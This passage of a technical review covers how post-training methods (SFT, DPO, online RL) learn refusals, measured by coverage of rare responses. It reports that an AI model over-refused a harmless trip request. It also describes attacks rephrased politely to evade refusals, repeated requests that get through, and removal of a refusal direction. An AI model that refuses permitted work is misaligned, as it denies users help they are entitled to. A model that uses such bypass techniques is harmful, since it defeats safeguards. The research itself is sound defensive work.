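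Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training small transformers to find routes through graphs, a task where they knew the exact probability of each correct response. Each graph had four valid routes, only one of which counted as correct. In 90 percent of the graphs one rule picked out the correct route, and in the other 10 percent the opposite rule did. The model could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily, while coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model got better on the common kind by getting worse on the rarer one. The two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N. In another experiment, KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the route, but the coverage profile did not.

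In a simpler version of the task, a lower KL divergence can go with worse results. Suppose the model knows both rules but not which one applies. If it splits its responses evenly between the two routes, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats. If it chooses the common rule's route 90 percent of the time, the divergence falls to 0.33 nats. But with eight attempts per graph, the model finds the correct route 99.6 percent of the time with the even split and only 95.7 percent with the uneven one, because it then misses 43 percent of the rarer graphs.

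Red-team data with few examples of some kind of harm could produce the same pattern. A developer who saves several versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the lowest average divergence may choose one that has nearly lost the ability to refuse that kind of request. Chen and colleagues propose comparing the saved versions in pairs and choosing the one with the lowest worst-case tail fraction against any other version. This method picked better versions in the graph task, but the experiments used an artificial problem and small models, so it is unclear how much it would help with refusals.

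### Response coverage

Both KL divergence and the coverage profile require a target policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define a measure that requires only a way to score responses. They call it response coverage:

C_π = E_{x∼ρ}[ 1 / π(Y*_x | x) ]

Y*_x is the set of responses that earn the highest possible reward on prompt x, and π(Y*_x | x) is their total probability. Response coverage is one divided by that probability, which is the expected number of attempts the policy needs to produce one of them. A lower number means better coverage. If every refusal earns the highest possible reward, the reference policy in the three-response example has a response coverage of 100.

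The chance that best-of-N sampling misses every top-scoring response is at most C_π / N. If the response coverage C_π is 100 and N is 1,000 attempts, the bound is 10 percent. The actual chance for the single prompt in the example is about 0.004 percent. The bound is this loose because it must also hold when coverage is uneven across prompts.

The average can mislead when coverage is uneven. Suppose a model refuses each of 999 harmful prompts half the time and one more prompt once in a million attempts. The response coverage is about 1,002, even though all but one of the prompts need only two attempts on average. If there is even one prompt the model never refuses, the response coverage is infinite. A developer would learn more from the full list of expected attempts, or at least from the median and the share of prompts above some limit.

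The result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. If a refusal with an explanation scores 1.0 and a curt refusal scores 0.9, the curt refusals don't count, and a model that reliably gives curt refusals appears to have very poor coverage. Counting every response above an acceptable score would suit refusals better.

Good response coverage at the start of training also doesn't necessarily last. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm starts with a response coverage of 6 or better and makes it exponentially worse while the average reward rises, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

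### Estimating the ratios in practice

The target policy doesn't exist before training, so a developer can't sample from it or look up its probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that developers therefore generally can't estimate either the KL divergence or the coverage profile. The exception is a target whose probabilities the developer can read, such as a teacher model. Otherwise, a developer can use a stand-in for the target, such as a related model that has already had refusal training, or the reference policy with an added instruction to decline harmful requests.

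The stand-in doesn't have to match the target policy exactly. Suppose the target is less than five times as likely as the stand-in to give any given response. An inequality from Chen and colleagues then implies that the share of the target's responses with a ratio above 500 is at most five times the share of the stand-in's responses with a ratio of 100 or above. If the stand-in's share is 2 percent, the target's is at most 10 percent. But if the target would use refusals that the stand-in hardly ever gives, good results for the stand-in are weak evidence that the reference policy covers the target.

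*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) gives a practical recipe for the ratios, which its experiments use to compare a base model with a deployed variant. One model writes the responses, and the software records the log probability of each token as it goes. The software then runs the prompt and the finished response through the other model once to obtain that model's log probabilities for the same tokens. Adding up the differences gives the log ratio for the whole response:

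ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t [ ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it in the response. The recipe limits the sum to between −50 and 50 before converting it into a ratio, which prevents numerical errors and doesn't affect tail fractions for any N up to about 10^21. The calculation is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. The log probabilities should reflect the sampling settings that produced the responses, because changing the temperature changes the policy.

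Measuring coverage of the target policy requires responses sampled from the stand-in. In the three-response example, about 990 of 1,000 responses from a good stand-in would be refusals, compared with about 10 of 1,000 from the reference policy.

The developer can then estimate the coverage profile by calculating the share of sampled responses with a ratio of at least N, for several values such as 10, 100, 10,000 and 1 million. If 50 out of 1,000 independent responses have a ratio of 100 or more, the estimate is 5 percent with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If none of the 1,000 do, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true share is about 0.3 percent. Separate figures for each category of harm would show whether one category is badly covered even if the others are not.

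Averaging the log ratios of the same responses estimates the KL divergence, but this estimate is less dependable than a tail fraction. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports that the average is unbiased but often has high variance, and proposes an estimator with lower variance. A single response with a log ratio of 200 can shift the average of 1,000 responses by 0.2 nats, but it can change a tail fraction by at most 0.1 percentage points. Developers should also say whether they report the divergence per token or for whole responses, since 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens.

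### Why a sample cannot show the largest ratio

C_glo and C_ε are maxima over all responses and many policies, but a sample contains only responses that one policy gave. Suppose the stand-in gives some response once in 10,000 times, and the reference policy gives it once in a trillion times. The ratio is 100 million, but a sample of 1,000 of the stand-in's responses has about a 90 percent chance of missing that response. The highest ratio in the sample might be 99, which is only a lower bound on the true maximum. The sample's highest ratio also tends to rise as the sample grows, so two teams with different sample sizes can't compare their figures.

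Effective sample size, a common check on such samples, does not help much. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as a given set of unequally weighted ones. *Open CDLM* (2026) cautions that a high value does not establish that the sample has explored the tail. Suppose a developer draws 100 responses from the reference policy in the three-response example and weights each one by its density ratio. There is about a one in three chance that all 100 simply comply. They then have identical weights, so the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, even though the sample contains none of the refusals that make up 99 percent of the target policy's output.

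Stored training data can have the same defect. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) distinguishes how precisely a set of stored responses estimates an average from whether the set contains any useful responses. If a model refuses certain prompts 1 percent of the time and a developer stores 16 responses to each, about 85 percent of those prompts will have no stored refusal, and reweighting the responses can't produce one. A dataset can therefore have poor coverage even if the reference policy it was drawn from has good coverage.

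### The same refusal in different words

Exact density ratios treat every wording as a separate response, which can make refusals look much less accessible than they are. Suppose the target policy refuses 99 percent of the time and divides its refusals evenly among 20 fixed templates, like those that *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* used for training. The reference policy refuses 1 percent of the time, almost always in its own words, and produces each template once in a million responses. The ratio for each template is 49,500, while the ratio for refusing in any words is 99. Even two models that both refuse almost every time can have large density ratios if they word their refusals differently.

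Chen and colleagues suggest a remedy for reasoning tasks, where many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Their answer-level profile compares the total probability of each final answer under the two policies, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. A version for refusals would compare the total probability of refusing. Grouping responses this way cannot increase the largest ratio or the KL divergence.

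Chen and colleagues state that grouping responses can't increase the coverage profile either, but this fails for some values of N. For example, suppose a target policy always refuses, using one wording half the time and a second wording the other half. The reference policy uses the first wording 45 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. If the wordings are counted separately, only the second has a ratio of 2 or more, so Cov_2 is 0.5. If they are counted together, refusals have a ratio of exactly 2, so Cov_2 is 1. The grouped figure is more meaningful here because it shows that the target policy refuses twice as often as the reference policy.

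A developer can estimate grouped ratios by sampling from both models on each prompt and having a classifier label the refusals. This is difficult when refusals are rare. At a refusal rate of 1 percent, 1,000 samples contain about 10 refusals, so the standard error is almost a third of the estimate. Labelling errors can matter even more. A classifier that mislabels 1 percent of compliant responses as refusals would double the apparent refusal rate and cut the estimated response coverage from 100 to 50.

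Adding up the probabilities of common refusal openings, similar to the measurements in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, reduces the sampling needed. But it misses refusals with unusual openings, and it counts as refusals responses that start by declining and then give the harmful information.

The exact ratios still matter to a developer who plans to train on fixed templates, because training then has to raise the probability of those particular sentences. In the template example, the reference policy would produce a refusal of its own about once in 100 attempts, but one of the 20 templates only about once in 50,000.

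## What training can learn where the data are thin

The harm from poor coverage depends on the training method, because each method handles responses missing from the data differently. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) train on stored responses, while online reinforcement learning samples new ones and scores them.

The differences are easiest to see in a simplified model that keeps a separate score for every response. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. What it learns about one response does not generalize to any other. Real language models share parameters between responses, which changes the results considerably, as a later part of this section explains.

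### Learning from stored responses

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a desired response y⁺ to each prompt, and training raises ln π(y⁺ | x). In the simplified model, a step of size α changes the score of each response y by

α · ( 1[y = y⁺] − π(y | x) )

where 1[y = y⁺] is 1 for the desired response and 0 for all others. Every other response loses score in proportion to its current probability, so training pushes hard on common responses and barely touches rare ones.

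In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy usually complied, refused 1 percent of the time and gave a rare, much more harmful response 0.1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on the refusal at first makes the rare response more likely, because it picks up some of the probability that ordinary compliance loses. Its probability is about 0.5 percent when the model refuses half the time and is back near 0.1 percent when the model refuses 99 percent of the time. A developer who stops there has made ordinary compliance about a hundred times rarer but has hardly changed the probability of the rare response. More training would eventually suppress that response too.

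DPO trains on pairs of responses, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

−ln σ( β · ln[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β · ln[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy for the same strength of preference. In the simplified model, each step raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. If every pair prefers the refusal to ordinary compliance, the probability of the rare harmful response changes almost as it does under supervised fine-tuning.

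The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. A policy that refuses 99 percent of the time and complies 1 percent of the time therefore has the same loss as one that refuses 9.9 percent of the time, complies 0.1 percent of the time, and spends the remaining 90 percent on responses that appear in no pair. This matters in practice because, as Song and colleagues point out, several researchers have seen the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall together during DPO. The lost probability must go to responses outside the data.

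### Scoring new responses

Online reinforcement learning usually begins with the same stored comparisons. The developer uses them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score r̂. The policy then generates responses of its own, and training maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A response missing from the comparisons can now affect training if the policy happens to generate it. Whether that helps depends on the score it gets. The policy that maximises this objective exactly is

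π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β )

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model scores refusals 1 and both harmful responses 0. In the three-response example, the best policy refuses 99.6 percent of the time and gives the rare harmful response about five times in a million, far less often than after supervised fine-tuning or DPO. But if no comparison contained the rare response, the reward model might score it 1 by mistake. The best policy would then give it 9 percent of the time, about 90 times as often as the reference policy. Testing the reward model on the reference policy's own responses would probably miss the mistake, because it affects only one response in a thousand. Bai and colleagues saw a similar error when their preference model scored human-written answers unlike anything it had trained on.

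If the reference policy assigns a response zero probability, the formula keeps that probability at zero, whatever the response's score. This excludes harmful responses that the reward model overrates, but it also excludes any refusals that the reference policy never gives.

### Why DPO needs wider coverage

Song and colleagues show that DPO and online reinforcement learning are not equivalent when coverage is incomplete. Some researchers had described them as equivalent in theory because the formula above is the best solution for both. Any DPO policy implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of its density ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. The two methods are equivalent if this implied reward is correct for every possible response, but training on a dataset can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

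The counterexample has three possible responses and no prompt. The reference policy gives only the first two. If the implied reward is too low by a small amount, √ε, for both of them, the average squared error is only ε, but their probabilities add up to exp(−√ε / β) instead of 1, and the third response gets the rest. If β is 0.1 and the implied reward is too low by 0.01, the policy gives the third response 9.5 percent of the time. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity.

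DPO's loss compares two responses, so an error that shifts both by the same amount cancels out, and DPO would not correct it even if it were large. Song and colleagues favored DPO by assuming there were no large shifts, and the guarantee still failed. However, their proof shows only that a bad policy can pass their accuracy test, not that DPO will usually find one. The third response might also be harmless, since the KL term, not the response's content, makes the objective collapse.

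With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to be at most a constant times C_glo · √ε, where C_glo is the largest density ratio any policy can reach.

For online reinforcement learning, the local constant C_ε replaces C_glo because the KL penalty applies to responses the policy generates. If the policy starts to give a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion times, that response appears in the samples and is penalized. With β at 0.1, always giving it would incur a penalty of about 2.1 units of reward, which exceeds any possible gain if scores range from 0 to 1. DPO applies its penalty only to responses in the dataset.

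Limiting the reward scores also limits how far the online policy can move from the reference policy. The reference policy has zero KL divergence from itself, so the best policy's expected reward must exceed the reference policy's by at least β times its KL divergence. If every score lies between −R′ and R′, the expected reward can rise by at most 2R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′ / β. Developers can enforce this range by clipping the reward model's scores. DPO's implied reward has no built-in limit because it is the logarithm of a ratio.

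This guarantee also requires an accurate reward model. Song and colleagues assume that its average squared error is small over prompts from the data and responses from the reference policy. For red-team data, that average leaves out any request the team never sent and gives very little weight to responses the attacked model rarely gives. The local constant may be no better than the global one. With scores from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, the limit on KL divergence from the argument above is 10 nats. Every policy in the three-response example lies within 6.9 nats, so the limit excludes none of them. The online guarantee has an advantage only if some responses are so rare under the reference policy that the limit excludes policies that favour them.

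### Adding an online penalty to DPO

A developer can train on the stored pairs and still limit how far the policy drifts. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which repeatedly computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, then samples responses from the current policy and uses them to penalise KL divergence from the reference policy. The method needs neither labels for the new responses nor a reward model.

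They tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with two sizes of the Pythia language model and three training runs for each result. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with HyPO | KL divergence with DPO | KL divergence with HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO also did better than DPO in general conversation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 26.0 percent to 28.4 percent with DPO and to 30.7 percent with HyPO. Its average score on the MT-Bench benchmark fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but was almost unchanged, at 8.09, with HyPO.

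The summarisation results still fell short of those other researchers had reported for online reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that a separate reward model generalises better. None of these tests involved refusals. The added penalty would discourage strange responses, but it would equally discourage a refusal that the reference policy almost never gives.

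### When shared parameters fill the gap

What a language model learns about one response also affects how it treats others. Suppose a model scores a response by adding one number for whether it declines and another for whether it explains the danger. It is trained on pairs that rank a curt refusal above plain compliance, and compliance with an explanation above compliance without one. The data contain no refusal with an explanation, but the model still scores that response highest because it has learned a positive number for each part.

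Song and colleagues showed this in a small simulation. They described each of 100 responses by 16 numerical features and generated 10,000 preference pairs from only 50 of the responses, which together varied along all 16 features. The best response was not among the 50, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning made it more probable, even as the preferred responses in the data became less probable. A fall in the probability of the refusals in the training data is therefore not always a bad sign.

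The second simulation removed the shared features and trained the model with DPO on pairs from half of 500 unrelated responses. The average probability of the other half rose, although the training pairs contained no information about which of those responses were good. DPO moved probability to responses outside the training data in both simulations, but toward a good response only in the one with shared features.

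Whether this helps with refusals depends on which features the model has learned. In the invented example, a response that opens by declining, explains the danger and then gives the harmful information anyway would also get the highest score, because nothing in the pairs distinguishes it from a real refusal. The simulation also had far more pairs than features, and the features described the true reward exactly, but neither is assured with red-team data.

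### What online training cannot see

Online training learns only from the responses it samples. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.01 and a developer samples eight responses, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7 percent. If every compliant response earns a reward of 0, the rewards in the other 92.3 percent of groups are identical, so those groups give GRPO no relative signal. Methods that don't compare rewards within a group have the same problem. Huang and colleagues note that when every reward is either 0 or 1, the estimated gradient of REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind GRPO, is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. A KL penalty still affects training on a group with no refusals, but it pulls the model towards the reference policy, which rarely refuses.

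When a group contains one refusal, training strongly reinforces it, which makes refusals more common in later groups and speeds up learning. At a refusal rate of 10 percent, 57 percent of groups contain at least one refusal, and at 50 percent almost every group contains both refusals and non-refusals. If the refusal rate starts at 1 in 10,000, however, only about one group in 1,250 contains a refusal, and training may end before the model has learned much from any.

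The same difficulty arises when the model almost always refuses. Once it refuses 99 percent of the time, only 7.7 percent of groups contain a harmful response. If the probability of a harmful response is 0.1 percent, only 0.8 percent of groups contain one. Online training therefore slows down as the remaining failures become rare.

Taking more samples helps, but a developer needs 298 per prompt for a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-100 refusal. A reward with more gradations makes it less likely that all eight responses tie, but it can train the model to write milder cruel limericks instead of refusing.

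### How new samples can improve coverage

DPO can also run online. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, gets them labeled, updates the policy, and samples again. If the first update makes good responses more common, the next batch contains more of them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed.

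They measure coverage by how much the features of responses vary under each policy, which can give a much smaller number than the largest density ratio. Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's, and C(r) the worst coverage at that distance. With n comparisons in a round, the new distance r′ satisfies roughly

r′² ≈ constant · C(r) / n

In an example with the constant set to 1 and C(r) = e^(2r), an upper bound from the same paper, a policy starts at a distance of 3, where C is about 403. With 1,600 comparisons per round, the distance falls to 0.50 after one round, 0.041 after two and 0.026 after three, for a total of 4,800 comparisons. Taking all 4,800 from the starting policy would reduce the distance only to 0.29, and reaching 0.026 that way would take nearly 600,000. But with only 40 comparisons per round, the first update would leave the policy no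 closer than it began, so further rounds would not help.

Kim and colleagues find that to get within a distance ε of the target, offline training needs on the order of C / ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R / ε), ignoring logarithmic factors, where R is an upper bound on the starting distance and C is the coverage coefficient at that distance. Both methods still need more comparisons when the starting policy has poor coverage. If the model almost never refuses, the first batch must be large enough to include some refusals.

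The proof assumes that the policy is a simple function of fixed features and can represent the target exactly. It also assumes that the target's own responses vary in every feature, that coverage worsens in a regular way with distance, and that rewards are bounded. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their rewards. They must also come from a judge with the right preferences, because otherwise the policy converges on the judge's mistakes.

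A variant that needs only two rounds removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage by drawing half of its samples from a distribution calculated in advance to vary every feature as usefully as possible. The other half come from the current policy. The calculation isn't yet feasible for real language models because it runs over every prompt and every possible response.

The experiments support the main result for ordinary tasks. On summarisation, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off and began to worsen after one pass. In general conversation, online training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 32.0 percent to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 percent over three rounds. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3 percent, which was higher than the online result after one round but lower than after two. Kim and colleagues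 did not test refusals, where good responses can be much rarer at the start than good summaries are.

### How coverage can collapse

Online training can also make coverage worse. In the simplified model with separate scores, REINFORCE changes each response's score by

α · π(y | x) · ( r(x, y) − r̄ )

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The factor π(y | x) means that a common, fairly good response gains faster than a rarer, better one.

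Suppose a model gives a clear refusal 17 percent of the time, with a reward of 1, and a hedged answer that reveals a little 50 percent of the time, with a reward of 0.9. The other 33 percent is made up of many different harmful responses, each rare, with a reward of 0. After 40 steps with α = 1, clear refusals have fallen to about 5 percent and hedged answers have risen to 91 percent. A developer watching the average reward would see steady progress, because it has risen from 0.62 to 0.87.

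Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. In the extreme case they construct, mentioned earlier, the best response becomes so rare that the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. They use exact gradients, so more samples would not help.

A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and with a weak penalty the best response can still become very rare.

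Their remedy is to reset the reference policy to the current policy at intervals and to use a strong penalty between resets. If training solves each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp( t · r(x, y) / β )

Here π_base is the model before the first round. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.1. But each of the ten rounds multiplies the odds of a response with reward 1 against one with reward 0 by only about 2.7, while the single round has to multiply them by about 22,000. Huang and colleagues prove, for versions of two common reinforcement-learning methods, that the total number of samples and steps needed when training in rounds grows only polynomially with the starting response coverage and 1/ε.

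Training never solves a round exactly, so another version of the theorem allows for small errors. It guarantees that, for most prompts, every policy produced during training gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. With 100 rounds, this holds for at least about 79 percent of prompts. Under the theorem, the remaining prompts could include the requests the model handles worst. Resets also can't create refusals for prompts the model never refused.

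Kim and colleagues point out that when the reference is reset each round, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest and the original model's restraining influence fades. In their test of REBEL, a related method that resets in this way, the win rate peaked at 43.8 percent in the third round and slipped to 42.9 percent by the fifth. The same process can amplify an error in the reward model. If the rare harmful response in the three-response example scores 1.1 and refusals score 1, the harmful response starts out a tenth as probable as refusing and overtakes it after about 23 rounds with β = 1. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, it would stay at about a quarter of the refusals' probability. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep checking the reward model on new samples and stop once refusals are reliable.

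### Training models to refuse harmful tool use

The gains from a fixed refusal dataset can be limited, as an experiment with DPO shows. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) studied models connected to software tools through the model context protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model do things such as read and edit files. The models often refused requests containing words like "hack" but carried out the same requests when phrased in friendly, neutral language.

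Halloran started from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and used GPT-4o to pick out the 1,150 attacks that file tools could carry out and to rewrite them as polite requests. He put 1,035 of these in the training set with 1,035 harmless requests, and kept the other 115 attacks for testing. For each attack, the preferred response was a fixed refusal message and the rejected one was the sequence of tool calls that would carry it out. DPO training used 4,410 preference pairs in all.

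Each model then responded to every test attack ten times. The strict refusal rate is the share of attacks that the model refused all ten times, while the mean refusal rate is the share of all responses that were refusals. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest strict rate both before training (23.8 percent) and after it (34 percent). A follow-up paper, *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026), gives mean rates for five models trained on the same data.

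| Model | Mean refusal rate before DPO | Mean refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% |

A model that refuses every attack 90 percent of the time has a mean rate of 90 percent but a strict rate of only about 35 percent, the share of attacks it refuses ten times in a row. Someone who can repeat a request ten times will usually get through. Halloran argues for the strict rate because a single successful attack can give an outsider control of a computer.

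Together, the two rates suggest that Llama-3.1-8B refuses about a third of the attacks very reliably and most of the others rarely. If it refused every attack with the same 43 percent probability, it would almost never refuse one ten times in a row, yet its strict rate is 34 percent. Training therefore achieved little for a large group of requests, which the average alone does not show.

Poor coverage could explain some of this. The fixed refusal may have been very improbable under the original models, particularly the two DeepSeek models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. DPO also compared only two kinds of response, the fixed refusal and the tool calls. In one published example, the trained Llama-3.2-1B cheerfully offered to help and asked about the user's directories. This was neither a refusal nor a tool call, so DPO did not directly discourage it. Longer training did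 not solve the problem for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Its training levelled off within 15 passes over the data, and its strict refusal rate did not improve significantly with 90.

But the experiment does not isolate coverage as the cause. The requests were designed to look harmless, so the models may have failed to detect the attacks. Halloran also updated only a small set of added parameters, at a low learning rate. In the follow-up, the software found similar training examples and placed them in the prompt as behaviour to follow or avoid, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's mean refusal rate from 35 to 95 percent without any training. The model could therefore refuse these requests when given relevant examples, and the dataset contained enough information to produce those refusals. To test coverage directly, a researcher would have to measure how often each model refuses each request before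 training, then compare the gains on requests it sometimes refuses with the gains on requests it almost never refuses.

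## Teaching refusals that the model would rarely write itself

When a model almost never refuses a request, a developer can train it on a refusal that the developer or another model wrote. But it may learn such unfamiliar text only superficially, or lose the refusal in later training.

### Refusals in base models

Developers have less to teach if the model already refuses some of the time, as many base models do. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted the responses that opened with common refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90 percent and 3 percent. The models always took the most probable next token, so the experiment can't show how often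 they would refuse the other 52 percent of harmful requests if their responses were sampled.

Chat training seems to have strengthened a tendency to refuse that Qwen and Gemma already had. Kissane and colleagues averaged the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is known as the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88 percent of harmful requests. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma nearly eliminated their refusals.

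LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralising explanations. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced replies that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Removing the direction did not stop it from refusing.

One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the newer models may have learned from ChatGPT refusals that people had posted online, though Kissane and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the request instead of answering. Commenters on the post suggested another explanation, which is that neither Qwen's nor Google's base models learned from the raw internet alone. Qwen's developers have used earlier Qwen models to write and filter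 pre-training data, and Google removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's. Chatbot text cannot fully explain the refusals, however, because Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused 13 percent of harmful requests, and refused all of them when the prompt introduced it as a helpful and polite assistant.

Small changes in format can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), 42.4 percent of a base model's responses to unsafe requests were harmful when they opened with one form of "Okay", but only 0.2 percent were when they opened with another form that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Opening with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse safe requests too, including one about stopping a Python process. Developers should therefore measure a base model's refusal rate in the format that training will use.

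Developers can also add refusals during pre-training. *Safety Pretraining* varied the speakers in its refusal dialogues, replacing "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular safety reflections to pre-training. Before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate on one test fell from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent, or to 1.01 percent in a second version. But pre-training can teach a model to refuse too much. The same paper reports that SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, declined to help with a request about a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate for it.

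### Fixed refusals

Developers who write refusals by hand often reuse a few fixed sentences, which are easy to write and obviously safe. Finished chat models' refusals are repetitive too. Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the first five words of the responses. The most common opening appeared in about 1 percent of responses to harmless instructions and over 20 percent of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

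Zhang and colleagues suspected that models learn such refusals much as they learn any other fixed sentence. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mixture of harmless and harmful instructions, pairing the harmful ones with a fixed refusal, a fixed unrelated sentence, or a natural response written for each request. Within about 100 training steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful instructions it had not trained on, but it never matched the natural responses word for word.

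That last result means little, because no model could guess the exact wording of a response it has never seen. But the test shows that a model can learn a fixed refusal without using anything about the request except whether it is harmful.

They also measured how far each kind of response was from what the model would have written. For each kind, they used the same four harmful prompts and calculated the loss and its gradient for the model's output layer. The gradient gives the size and direction of the change that training would make to that layer.

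| Response to learn | Loss | Size of gradient | Similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural response to the request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

A similarity of 1 means two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The fixed refusal was nearly as unlikely under the model as the arbitrary sentence. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1 percent, compared with 29 percent for a token of a natural response.

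Length could explain much of this gap. Suppose a natural response has 150 tokens and the first ten are just as improbable as those of the fixed refusal. If the other 140 average a loss of 0.84, the average for the whole response is still 1.23. Later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones, so a low average doesn't show that the model was likely to start refusing. Zhang and colleagues caution that these measurements don't separate the effects of length, relevance to the request, and familiarity to the model.

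Leaving out the stock sentence may also reduce over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that refusal statements made models more likely to rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing gave fewer false refusals and were about as safe.

### Naturalness-enhanced safety targets

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing fixed refusals with naturalness-enhanced safety targets (NEST), responses that resemble the model's usual writing and address the particular request. They reason that later training is less likely to overwrite a refusal that fits the model's other behaviour.

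The chat version of each base model wrote the responses for supervised fine-tuning, instructed to analyse how and why each request was harmful. The chat versions of Qwen and Llama tended to give stock refusals, so Zhang and colleagues first weakened that tendency. This step cut the share of responses written for Llama that opened with a conventional refusal phrase from 94 percent to 0.2 percent, and raised the average length from 36 words to 117. Zhang and colleagues removed empty and malformed responses but checked only samples of the rest for harmful content, which is a risk when a model with weakened safeguards writes them.

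The DPO version used the selection method described earlier, with 50 candidates per prompt from the model being trained. Unlike the supervised version, it can't teach a refusal that never appears among the candidates.

### Harmful responses before and after further fine-tuning

In the supervised experiments, each base model was trained on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca to test whether the refusals would last. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful response before and after this second stage. The middle column shows the results of training on the chat models' ordinary responses.

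| Base model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary chat responses | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

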